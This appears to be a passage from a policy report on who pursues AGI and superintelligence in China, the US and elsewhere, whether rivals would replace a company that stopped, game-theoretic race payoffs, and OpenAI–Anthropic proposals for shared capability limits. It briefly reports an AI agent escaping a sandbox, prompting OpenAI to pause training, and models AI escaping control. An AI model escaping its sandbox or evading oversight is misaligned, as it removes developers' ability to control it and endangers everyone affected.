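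Scientists with these ambitions can reach the top leadership. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by President Xi Jinping. Zheng sees AGI as machines that can perceive, act in and adapt to the world. Qian thinks such scientists have influenced policy, because the Five-Year Plan encourages types of AI similar to those that Chinese researchers had already proposed as routes to AGI.

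The Party is also paying more attention to AI's risks. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an intelligence explosion (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article suggests that superintelligence is no longer too strange a subject for official publications, but it doesn't show that the government wants such a system. Some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it didn't call for a slowdown.

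The Chinese state supports AGI research as one of many long-term bets, but it hasn't publicly made AGI a national target. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near and will change everything. Outsiders can't rule out a secret project, but one large enough to compete with the leading American developers would need a huge number of advanced chips, which China is short of.

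### What Chinese companies say they want

China's AI companies are much more open about wanting AGI than its government is. ChinaTalk collected statements from several of their leaders in early 2025.

| Company | Its leader's position on AGI |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | "Our destination is AGI" |
| Alibaba | AGI is the company's "ultimate goal" |
| Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai | The company needs to "plan for AGI based on large models" |
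| Moonshot AI | AGI is "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years" |
| MiniMax | The road to AGI is like the Long March |
| Baidu | The most powerful AI is "far from AGI", and nobody knows how to reach it |

Five of these six companies have spoken of AGI as a goal, compared with three Chinese companies in Aguirre's 2025 count. A more cautious count is four, leaving out MiniMax, because Qian reports that its Chinese peers widely see it as a purely commercial company with no AGI ambition.

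Some of this may be marketing, as in the United States. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's economic output, an argument that would appeal to investors. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his plans for AGI shortly before the company went public.

DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI is harder to dismiss. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reaffirmed his commitment to AGI. He was talking to investors, so this may have been partly a sales pitch. But DeepSeek has no conventional business model and gives its models away, which is an odd strategy for a company that only wants profits.

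DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of China's main AI conference. The Chinese state therefore owns part of a company that says it wants AGI, though the state's reason could be national pride or profit rather than AGI.

Chinese developers have also begun to talk about AI that improves itself. Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI models, predicted in March that "self-evolution" would be the most important AI trend of the coming year (quoted in Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*). According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu is aiming for a "fully self-training" model next, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

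Companies have good reasons to automate programming and research even if they don't care about AGI. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code, but did not mention AGI-style self-improvement. Qian warns that analysts who look only for American terms such as "AGI" could miss this kind of work. But analysts who treat every coding tool as a step towards AGI would wrongly count most software companies as pursuing it.

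The companies may also mean something more modest by AGI. Graylin, who attended the July conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese developers define it as "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. A system that smart would count as AGI as most people use the term, but not as superintelligence. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

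There are exceptions. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, has said the company's AGI research is about superintelligence and how to keep it aligned with human values. Wu said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a starting point and superintelligence the final aim. There is therefore good evidence that several leading Chinese companies want AGI, but the evidence that they want superintelligence comes mainly from two of them.

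### What Chinese researchers want

The directors of several prominent Chinese research institutes describe AGI as their field's goal. Many of them expect to reach it through "embodied AI" (具身智能), AI that controls a robot or another physical machine.

Zhang Peng describes one way this could work. Researchers first build a model that understands language and images and can predict how the physical world will respond to an action. Then they put it in a robot. If the robot drops a cup, the model uses the result to correct its prediction or its grip. After enough attempts, the system might learn things about the world that no collection of text contains.

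OpenAI and Anthropic are counting more on automated software research, which could go very fast because a program can repeat an experiment thousands of times while a robot clears a table. Qian points out that the Chinese approach would be much slower, and that each country favours a theory that suits what it already has. The United States has more advanced chips, and China has more factories and robots.

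Chinese scientists don't all agree on how to reach AGI or whether it should be the goal. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, thinks large models will remain the foundation and embodied AI will build on them. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, thinks bringing useful AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand story of AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, takes a similar view.

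It is hard to tell how many Chinese researchers share each view. Qian quotes people who have spoken publicly about AGI, which underrepresents researchers who never think about it. Some scientists present their AGI research as a contribution to AI+ because officials want practical benefits, and this could make them seem less ambitious than they are. Other researchers might use the word AGI only because they want a grant and the funder's guide uses it. The evidence shows that some of China's most influential scientists are pursuing AGI, but not that most of the country's researchers are.

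### China's chips and money

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's biggest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even Huawei's best chips need more energy to do the same work.

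Comparing two sites doesn't measure the gap between two countries, and Chinese companies also use chips outside China. Graylin reports that they still train their most advanced models largely on recent Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad. Horinger is therefore a better guide to what Huawei can build than to what DeepSeek or Alibaba can use.

Chinese companies also spend less than American ones. In early 2025 Alibaba promised about $52.4 billion for cloud and AI equipment over three years, or $17.5 billion a year. ChinaTalk called it the largest investment of its kind by a private Chinese company. Amazon spent $77.8 billion in 2024 and Microsoft $75.6 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. That averages $162.5 billion per company, more than nine times Alibaba's yearly figure.

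Some Chinese funding announcements sound larger than they are. The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) to support AI over five years, or $28 billion a year. The money covers robotics, new materials and small aircraft as well as chips and models. By comparison, Stargate, an American venture building data centres for OpenAI, set out to spend $100 billion a year.

Chinese companies may be spending little either because they don't want AGI enough to pay for it or because they can't buy the chips. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer blamed American export controls. The Skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them among small data centres, many of which were partly idle. The Skeptic thought nobody believed in AGI strongly enough to gather the chips in one place.

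That argument was good in early 2025 but is weaker now. The Five-Year Plan calls for a study of "ultra-large" computing clusters, and for a national network that would send work to data centres with spare capacity. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant writing for DigiChina, thinks the network is mainly meant to get more out of scarce chips. It would help ordinary companies run AI, but it wouldn't automatically help anyone train a frontier model, because training works best when thousands of chips are close together and constantly exchange data.

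Chinese developers have still produced impressive models with fewer chips. VandeHei puts these models about half a year behind the best American ones, while noting that nobody can reliably measure the gap. Brookings credits much of this success to more efficient methods. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, for example, only part of the model processes each word, which saves computing power. Chinese companies also store a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Some have probably also trained on the outputs of American models.

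If being half a year behind counts as near the frontier, Moonshot is arguably a serious contender too. Including it would raise this report's highest plausible count from ten companies to eleven, or to twelve with MiniMax. The Chinese contenders would still be a very small part of the country's AI industry, since Wuhan alone had about a thousand AI companies in 2024.

### What the American government is seeking

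According to VandeHei, America thinks that the first nation to reach superintelligence "wins everything". That is a fair description of how many people in the AI industry talk, but a less accurate one of American policy. The government gives companies that want AGI many kinds of help, most of which would make just as much sense if it only wanted a strong technology industry.

Under President Joe Biden, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China and later tried to limit other countries' access to American AI technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite reports that the government did this partly to secure a lead in AGI. They found the Trump administration more sceptical about AGI in 2025, and more interested in keeping the world dependent on American chips and software.

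Trump's AI Action Plan of that year aims for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", mainly by removing obstacles to building and using AI. Chorzempa sees striking similarities with the Five-Year Plan, since both governments treat AI as crucial to their rivalry and want to speed up its development and use. He thinks the biggest difference is the Chinese state's more active role. Both countries are competing over AI, but neither document shows that they are competing to build AGI.

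In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the American government race to AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program". No such programme is publicly known. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, whose founding order also refers to the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to build AI tools and computing systems for scientific research, a much narrower goal than AGI.

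On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and called it the Super Intelligence Force, the Washington Examiner reported. The name is weak evidence that the government wants superintelligence, because five days earlier Trump had ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so any AI task force might have had the same name.

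Senior officials have nevertheless made some claims about superintelligence itself. In Thompson's article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China, because a superintelligent China could disable American nuclear and cyber forces. Sheehan adds that nuclear experts find this hard to believe. An official who accepted Bessent's argument would have a reason to want America to build superintelligence first, but an equally strong reason to want an agreement that nobody builds it.

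The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, jacquesthibs reports, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting gave few details. Both governments could adopt guardrails and still develop AI further, so the agreement doesn't show that either has turned against AGI.

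The lack of a government AGI project also means something different in each country. American companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars, so the US government can get AGI without funding a project or even stating it as a goal. Chinese companies have less money and fewer chips, so if the Chinese government wanted to win a race to AGI, it would probably have to intervene much more than it has so far.

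### Other governments

One way to find other governments with this aim is to look for official documents that fund AGI or superintelligence by name. China meets this test through its science foundation's guide and its industry ministry's funding round, at least if 通用人工智能 means AGI. The United States now meets it too, but only because it renamed AI.

South Korea comes closer to a deliberate commitment. In early 2025 its science ministry announced plans for an AGI research project of about 1 trillion won, or roughly $700 million. Anthropic spent about that much on computing power and infrastructure each week in the third quarter of 2026. That budget could support good research, but not a frontier developer.

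Many other governments seem more interested in getting access to AI than in building AGI. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Graylin describes its agenda as training, practical skills, and access to computing power and data for developing countries. In submissions to the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance that month, governments also made building their own capacity their top priority, while most other groups put safety first.

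The test can still miss a government that pays for AGI research without using the term. A ministry might finance a "national language model" or a large public computing cluster, and the researchers who use it might hope to build AGI. The test can also overstate the commitment of a government that puts AGI in the title of an ordinary grant programme because the term is fashionable.

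## Whether others would build it if the leading companies stopped

At most a dozen companies both want AGI and have the means to attempt it. Their leaders can still say that if one of them stopped, somebody else would take its place. This replacement argument has five steps:

1. Another developer wants to build superintelligence, or soon would.
2. It has the staff, chips, money and methods, or could get them.
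3. It would finish nearly as soon.
4. Its version would be at least as dangerous.
5. The first company's decision to stop would not persuade other companies or governments to slow down.

The conclusion is that stopping achieves nothing, so the company may as well carry on. The argument needs all five steps. For instance, if a replacement arrives two years late, stopping has gained two years. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their models safer. Katja Grace, who led one of the surveys of AI researchers' forecasts, thinks people often overlook gains of this kind. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she describes a habit of treating any delay that can't last forever as no delay at all.

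### If one company stopped

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, work on AGI could continue without any new developers, because four other Western developers want to build it and can already train frontier models. Most of Anthropic's customers would presumably switch to the next best model.

If Anthropic stopped, the owners of the chips it rents would look for new customers. If the other four developers had split those chips among themselves at the end of 2025, their combined computing power would have grown by 24%. If OpenAI had rented them all, its computing power would have grown by 68%.

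Staff can move quickly too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman was back within five days. The board hadn't announced a plan to stop building AGI, so the episode doesn't directly show what staff would do if a company stopped, but a rival came close to hiring almost all of a frontier developer's staff in less than a week. People who left OpenAI have also started competitors. Former employees founded Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, later started xAI.

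Some of Anthropic's researchers already think the companies should stop training new models, so they would have little reason to move elsewhere to do the same work.

The reactions of rivals and governments are much harder to predict. If a company worth more than a trillion dollars closed because it thought its own product was too dangerous, few people could dismiss this as marketing. But no frontier developer has closed for this reason. The nearest recent case is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for training. Constantin reports that OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Rivals had good reason to expect OpenAI to resume, so the episode is poor evidence of how they would respond to a permanent stop.

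*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one leading company should close before the others do. Investors might sue, but the post says that closing would probably be legal for Anthropic, a public benefit corporation (a company with a public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders), and that fear of a lawsuit is a terrible reason to risk killing everyone. Shareholders would also struggle to stop Anthropic's founders, who can outvote them on most matters. The post asks people who would support a shutdown later but not now which conditions would justify one and how anybody would recognise them.

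A more serious objection is that a careful company that stopped would hand its position to a reckless one. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects the idea that reckless firms are too incompetent to matter. It cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing, whose managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX that led to two crashes and 346 deaths. Both companies are still giants. These examples support the worry about who would take over, but the page also calls the more cautious AI companies reckless.

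In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Samin asks what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have. If the two companies are equally dangerous, the world is no less safe without Anthropic, and any delay from its departure is a gain. But its departure could be a disaster if Anthropic would halve the danger by getting there first. So two people can agree that OpenAI would carry on and still disagree about whether Anthropic should.

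### What followers take from the leaders

If all the leading American developers stopped, Chinese companies would be the most obvious successors. How soon they could build superintelligence depends on how much of their progress they make without relying on American work.

Some of it comes from distillation, in which a developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn the method as well as the result.

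In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (Z.ai) of collecting billions of tokens, which are small pieces of text, from American models since at least late 2024. Moonshot, for example, trained its Kimi-K3 model partly on output from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and said it made their work significantly faster and cheaper. Just Security reported that Anthropic had earlier disclosed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it traced to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

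China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that some American firms have disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. It also accused the United States of trying to protect a monopoly on computing power and data. The ministry defended distillation more than it denied that the six companies had used it.

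The agencies have better evidence that the companies use distillation than that they depend on it. They infer the dependence from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but measuring it would require knowing how good the Chinese models would be without American data. At least one detail also looks wrong. The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

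Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). It found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for restrictions on chips. An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation, or training a model on another model's output, was the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

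The agencies' account, if correct, weakens the case that China would soon build superintelligence if America stopped, because companies that rely on copying would run out of better models to copy. Suppose, for example, that American models improve by 12 points a year on some scale, and Chinese models are six points, or half a year, behind. If American companies stopped improving their models but kept selling them, Chinese developers might catch up in another half-year and then have to continue alone.

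| Chinese progress without better models to copy | Time to reach the level American developers would have reached in two years | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 10 points a year | 2.9 years | 11 months |

Amodei's earlier prediction that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" is wrong in the first row and roughly right in the second. If the Americans also withdrew their models from sale, the slower case would take five years. They couldn't withdraw everything, since developers would keep the data they had already collected and anyone could still run the open-weight models that companies have released.

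Other companies' dependence on the leaders matters much less if only one leader stops. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies have collected data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, those companies could still collect data from the other three.

### Whether demand would lead to the same systems

A replacement could also come from companies that don't want AGI. Banks, law firms and hospitals want software that makes fewer mistakes and can work longer without help, and a developer that only wanted their money would still try to build it. A coding agent that can do a week of an engineer's work would also be useful for AI research, so customers who want better coding tools could pay for much of the development of an automated AI researcher. Even MiniMax, which its peers see as purely commercial, has AI write most of its new code.

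Grace thinks people overestimate such economic forces, and lists valuable technologies that developed far more slowly than they could have. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic enhancement, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. Some useful inventions are delayed even though nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from the mould until 1939.

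These cases are good evidence that not every profitable technology arrives promptly, but weaker evidence about AI in 2026. Penicillin had no customers before somebody learned to make it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic together have sales of more than $100 billion a year. Regulators can also keep a vaccine off the market more easily than they can take away a product that a billion people already use.

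Demand for better products might still stop short of superintelligence. Grace compares an AI that would destroy its owner to a machine that sprays filth in the user's eyes, which nobody has to ban because nobody wants one. The comparison works only if developers know in advance which system would be destructive. If each slightly more capable model sells well, a company that never wanted superintelligence could build it by mistake.

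A purely commercial developer would probably reach AGI more slowly, though. It would have less reason to fund long experiments that don't lead to a product, and it might use its chips to serve customers instead. If the companies that want AGI closed, demand for AI would probably still lead to some progress towards it, but there is no evidence that the remaining companies would keep to the present timetable.

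### What has happened since 2023

In late 2023, some people on AI safety forums argued that only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had a serious route to AGI. The founders of these companies had believed in AGI when scientists found the subject embarrassing and it attracted little money. On this view, if the three companies closed, others might neglect AGI, as sometimes happens with promising start-up ideas. Ordinary businesses would still develop it eventually, but perhaps decades later.

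This was badly wrong about who would join the race. Musk had already started xAI that July. Meta and Safe Superintelligence joined in 2024, and by the end of 2025 Microsoft, Alibaba and DeepSeek had all said they wanted AGI or something beyond it. Money was part of the attraction for at least Alibaba, whose chief executive made a commercial argument for AGI.

But the three leaders didn't stop, so nobody can observe what would have happened if they had. The newcomers could read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and see how much customers would pay. With the leaders gone, Meta might have kept its chips for advertising, and there would have been fewer strong models to distil. The record since 2023 shows that successful AI companies attract imitators, but not that others would have succeeded without them.

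The forum argument may therefore have been right about 2023 but wrong about 2026. A successor today would start with a proven method, a large market, many trained researchers and free open-weight models, all of which would outlast a shutdown. The leading companies have helped create these advantages, so their claim that somebody else could take over becomes more accurate the longer they continue.

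### When racing is a mistake even for a selfish developer

Even if rivals would carry on, it doesn't follow that a company should want to beat them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates the fact that many people are building AI quickly from the question of whether doing so is in their interest. Chess champions would be making a mistake if they played hard at chess in an event that gave prizes only for checkers. The essay's main comparison is to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so a city can't tell whether it wants one by watching its neighbours bring theirs in.

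In a classic arms race, one side can pull ahead and win, but *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) argues that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. This difference matters because people cite the race to justify imposing large risks on everyone else. They also cite it as a reason not to try to coordinate, assuming that rivals have too much to gain from racing to consider anything else.

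*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar point with game theory. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither raced. The post agrees that this describes nuclear arms races but argues that it doesn't describe the AI race.

Two tables with invented numbers show the difference. Developers A and B can each race or hold back. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the prize, so racing is worth 50 to each on average. If both hold back, they build the technology later and share the benefits, worth 60 to each. In the first table, racing is perfectly safe.

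| No danger | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 60, B gets 60 | A gets 0, B gets 100 |
| **A races** | A gets 100, B gets 0 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

A should race, because racing gives it 100 instead of 60 if B holds back, and 50 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back.

Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a 30% chance that the AI escapes control and each developer loses 100. A developer that races alone gets 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 on average. If both race, each gets 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. A developer that holds back while the other races gets 0.7 × 0 − 0.3 × 100 = −30.

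| 30% danger if anyone races | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 60, B gets 60 | A gets −30, B gets 40 |
| **A races** | A gets 40, B gets −30 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, even if A cares only about itself. But if B races, A should still race, because 5 is better than −30. A's best move therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If q is the chance that B holds back, then holding back gives A an average of 60q − 30(1 − q), while racing gives 40q + 5(1 − q). Holding back gives the higher average when q is above about 0.64, so A should hold back if it is more than about 64% confident that B will.

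The two tables differ in how much danger developers believe there is. With these payoffs, racing is no longer the best response to a cautious rival once the danger exceeds 20%. If losing control of AI is ten times as bad as in the table, the threshold falls below 4%. *If Anyone Builds It* puts Amodei's estimate of the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10% to 25%. His estimate covers AI in general, not only a race, but a developer who held it could easily be in the situation the second table describes.

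If a second racer increases the danger, a developer can do best by holding back even when its rival races. With the original payoffs, holding back is better for A if its entry would raise the danger from 30% to more than 53%. If losing control is ten times as bad, a rise to just over 33% is enough. A selfish developer who fears extinction should therefore care a great deal whether its own haste adds a few percentage points to the risk.

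Fear of what a rival would do with the technology has the opposite effect. If A values losing to B at −50 instead of 0, it needs to be 72% confident that B will hold back before it slows down. A leader who accepts the argument that authoritarian countries would win therefore demands more reassurance before slowing down, though this doesn't make racing safe.

### How a false belief can keep a race going

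In the second table, both developers will race if each is convinced that the other will. Each then gets 5 instead of 60, and can cite the other's racing as proof that it was right. But each may be wrong about how the other would behave if it felt reassured that its rival would not race.

In a famous case, the United States raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, whose program was much weaker than people believed. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, and several colleagues warned the American government that Germany might build a bomb, and their fear helped bring about the Manhattan Project. By 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. Germany continued only a small effort to build a reactor, which never sustained a chain reaction.

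The Americans didn't learn that Germany had no serious bomb programme until late 1944, when an intelligence mission found German research papers in Strasbourg. By then the American project had factories, tens of thousands of workers and another enemy to use the bomb against. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned after learning about Germany, but almost everyone else stayed, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two bombs on Japan. An AI company with hundreds of billions of dollars in compute commitments might also carry on after learning that its rivals were willing to stop.

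The scientists also tried to slow Germany down by keeping results secret. Szilard persuaded colleagues not to publish measurements suggesting that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, whose own tests suggested it would not, relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference the secrecy made. Under a wider arrangement, journals recorded who had made a discovery but delayed its publication. Grace cites this as one way AI researchers could avoid helping competitors.

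The comparison with AI has limits. German physicists worked in secret, but AI developers sell their models and can test each other's products, so they know their rivals are real. If they hold a false belief, it is probably about whether those rivals would accept a joint halt, and no captured document can settle that. The heads of AI companies can also talk to each other, whereas the American government could not have proposed a halt to Berlin in 1942.

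A false belief also does not prove that the decision was wrong at the time. If Germany had been close to a bomb, an American halt could have been catastrophic, and nobody in 1942 could be sure that it wasn't close. Holding back from AI could also be a mistake if a rival were both determined to build it and able to control it. But an atomic bomb had no goals and could not act against the country that built it, so the Manhattan Project was closer to the first table than to the second.

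The Soviet Union was a real rival. Its spies stole American designs, and its first atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American one. The American project began as a race against Germany but helped the Soviet Union catch up, much as American AI models may now be helping Chinese developers.

### Proposals to stop together

An agreement among the leading companies would remove the most immediate replacements for any one company that stopped. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for shared limits on AI's capability is one attempt at such an agreement. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

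They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of 25%, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If the probability is always 50%, its perplexity is 2.

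Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores a few days earlier. He acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He proposed that each developer promise not to pass a given limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores in return, offered to work on shared measures, and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he doubts that perplexity can be the only basis for an agreement, because it measures a model only after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which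 developers reward a model for doing tasks well, doesn't affect the score. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, and Kaplan argues that the limit would push developers to do so. He also thinks the measure is easy to game.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year of progress at the current pace would take about 1.9 years under a cap, or between 1.3 and 2.9 years across the range. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading closed models. The slowdown could be smaller if companies responded to a cap by spending much more on reinforcement learning.

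Neither company has settled how to enforce a limit. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei's September plan is more detailed about checking compliance. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, a step Anthropic committed to without waiting for its competitors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, with help from their governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. After that, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

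Good evaluators could persuade developers to hold back even if the prize and the danger stayed the same. In the second payoff table, two developers who are each 50% confident that the other will hold back will both race. If the evaluators' inspections raise that confidence to 80%, both will hold back.

Agreements among competitors could also weaken competition, which OpenAI argues gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. A few leading companies could write limits that suit them and make it harder for newcomers to catch up, which is a reason to involve governments and outside evaluators.

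An American agreement wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who are about half a year behind. If distillation matters as much as the American agencies say, these developers would slow down soon after catching up, which would leave more time to negotiate with China. If it matters little, the Americans would have only about six months before they had to bring China into the agreement, give up their lead or start racing again.

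OpenAI and Anthropic now both say they want common limits. They have given up little by saying so, since neither has so far had to stop at such a limit. But if both mean it, each is wrong to assume that the other would carry on regardless of what it did itself.
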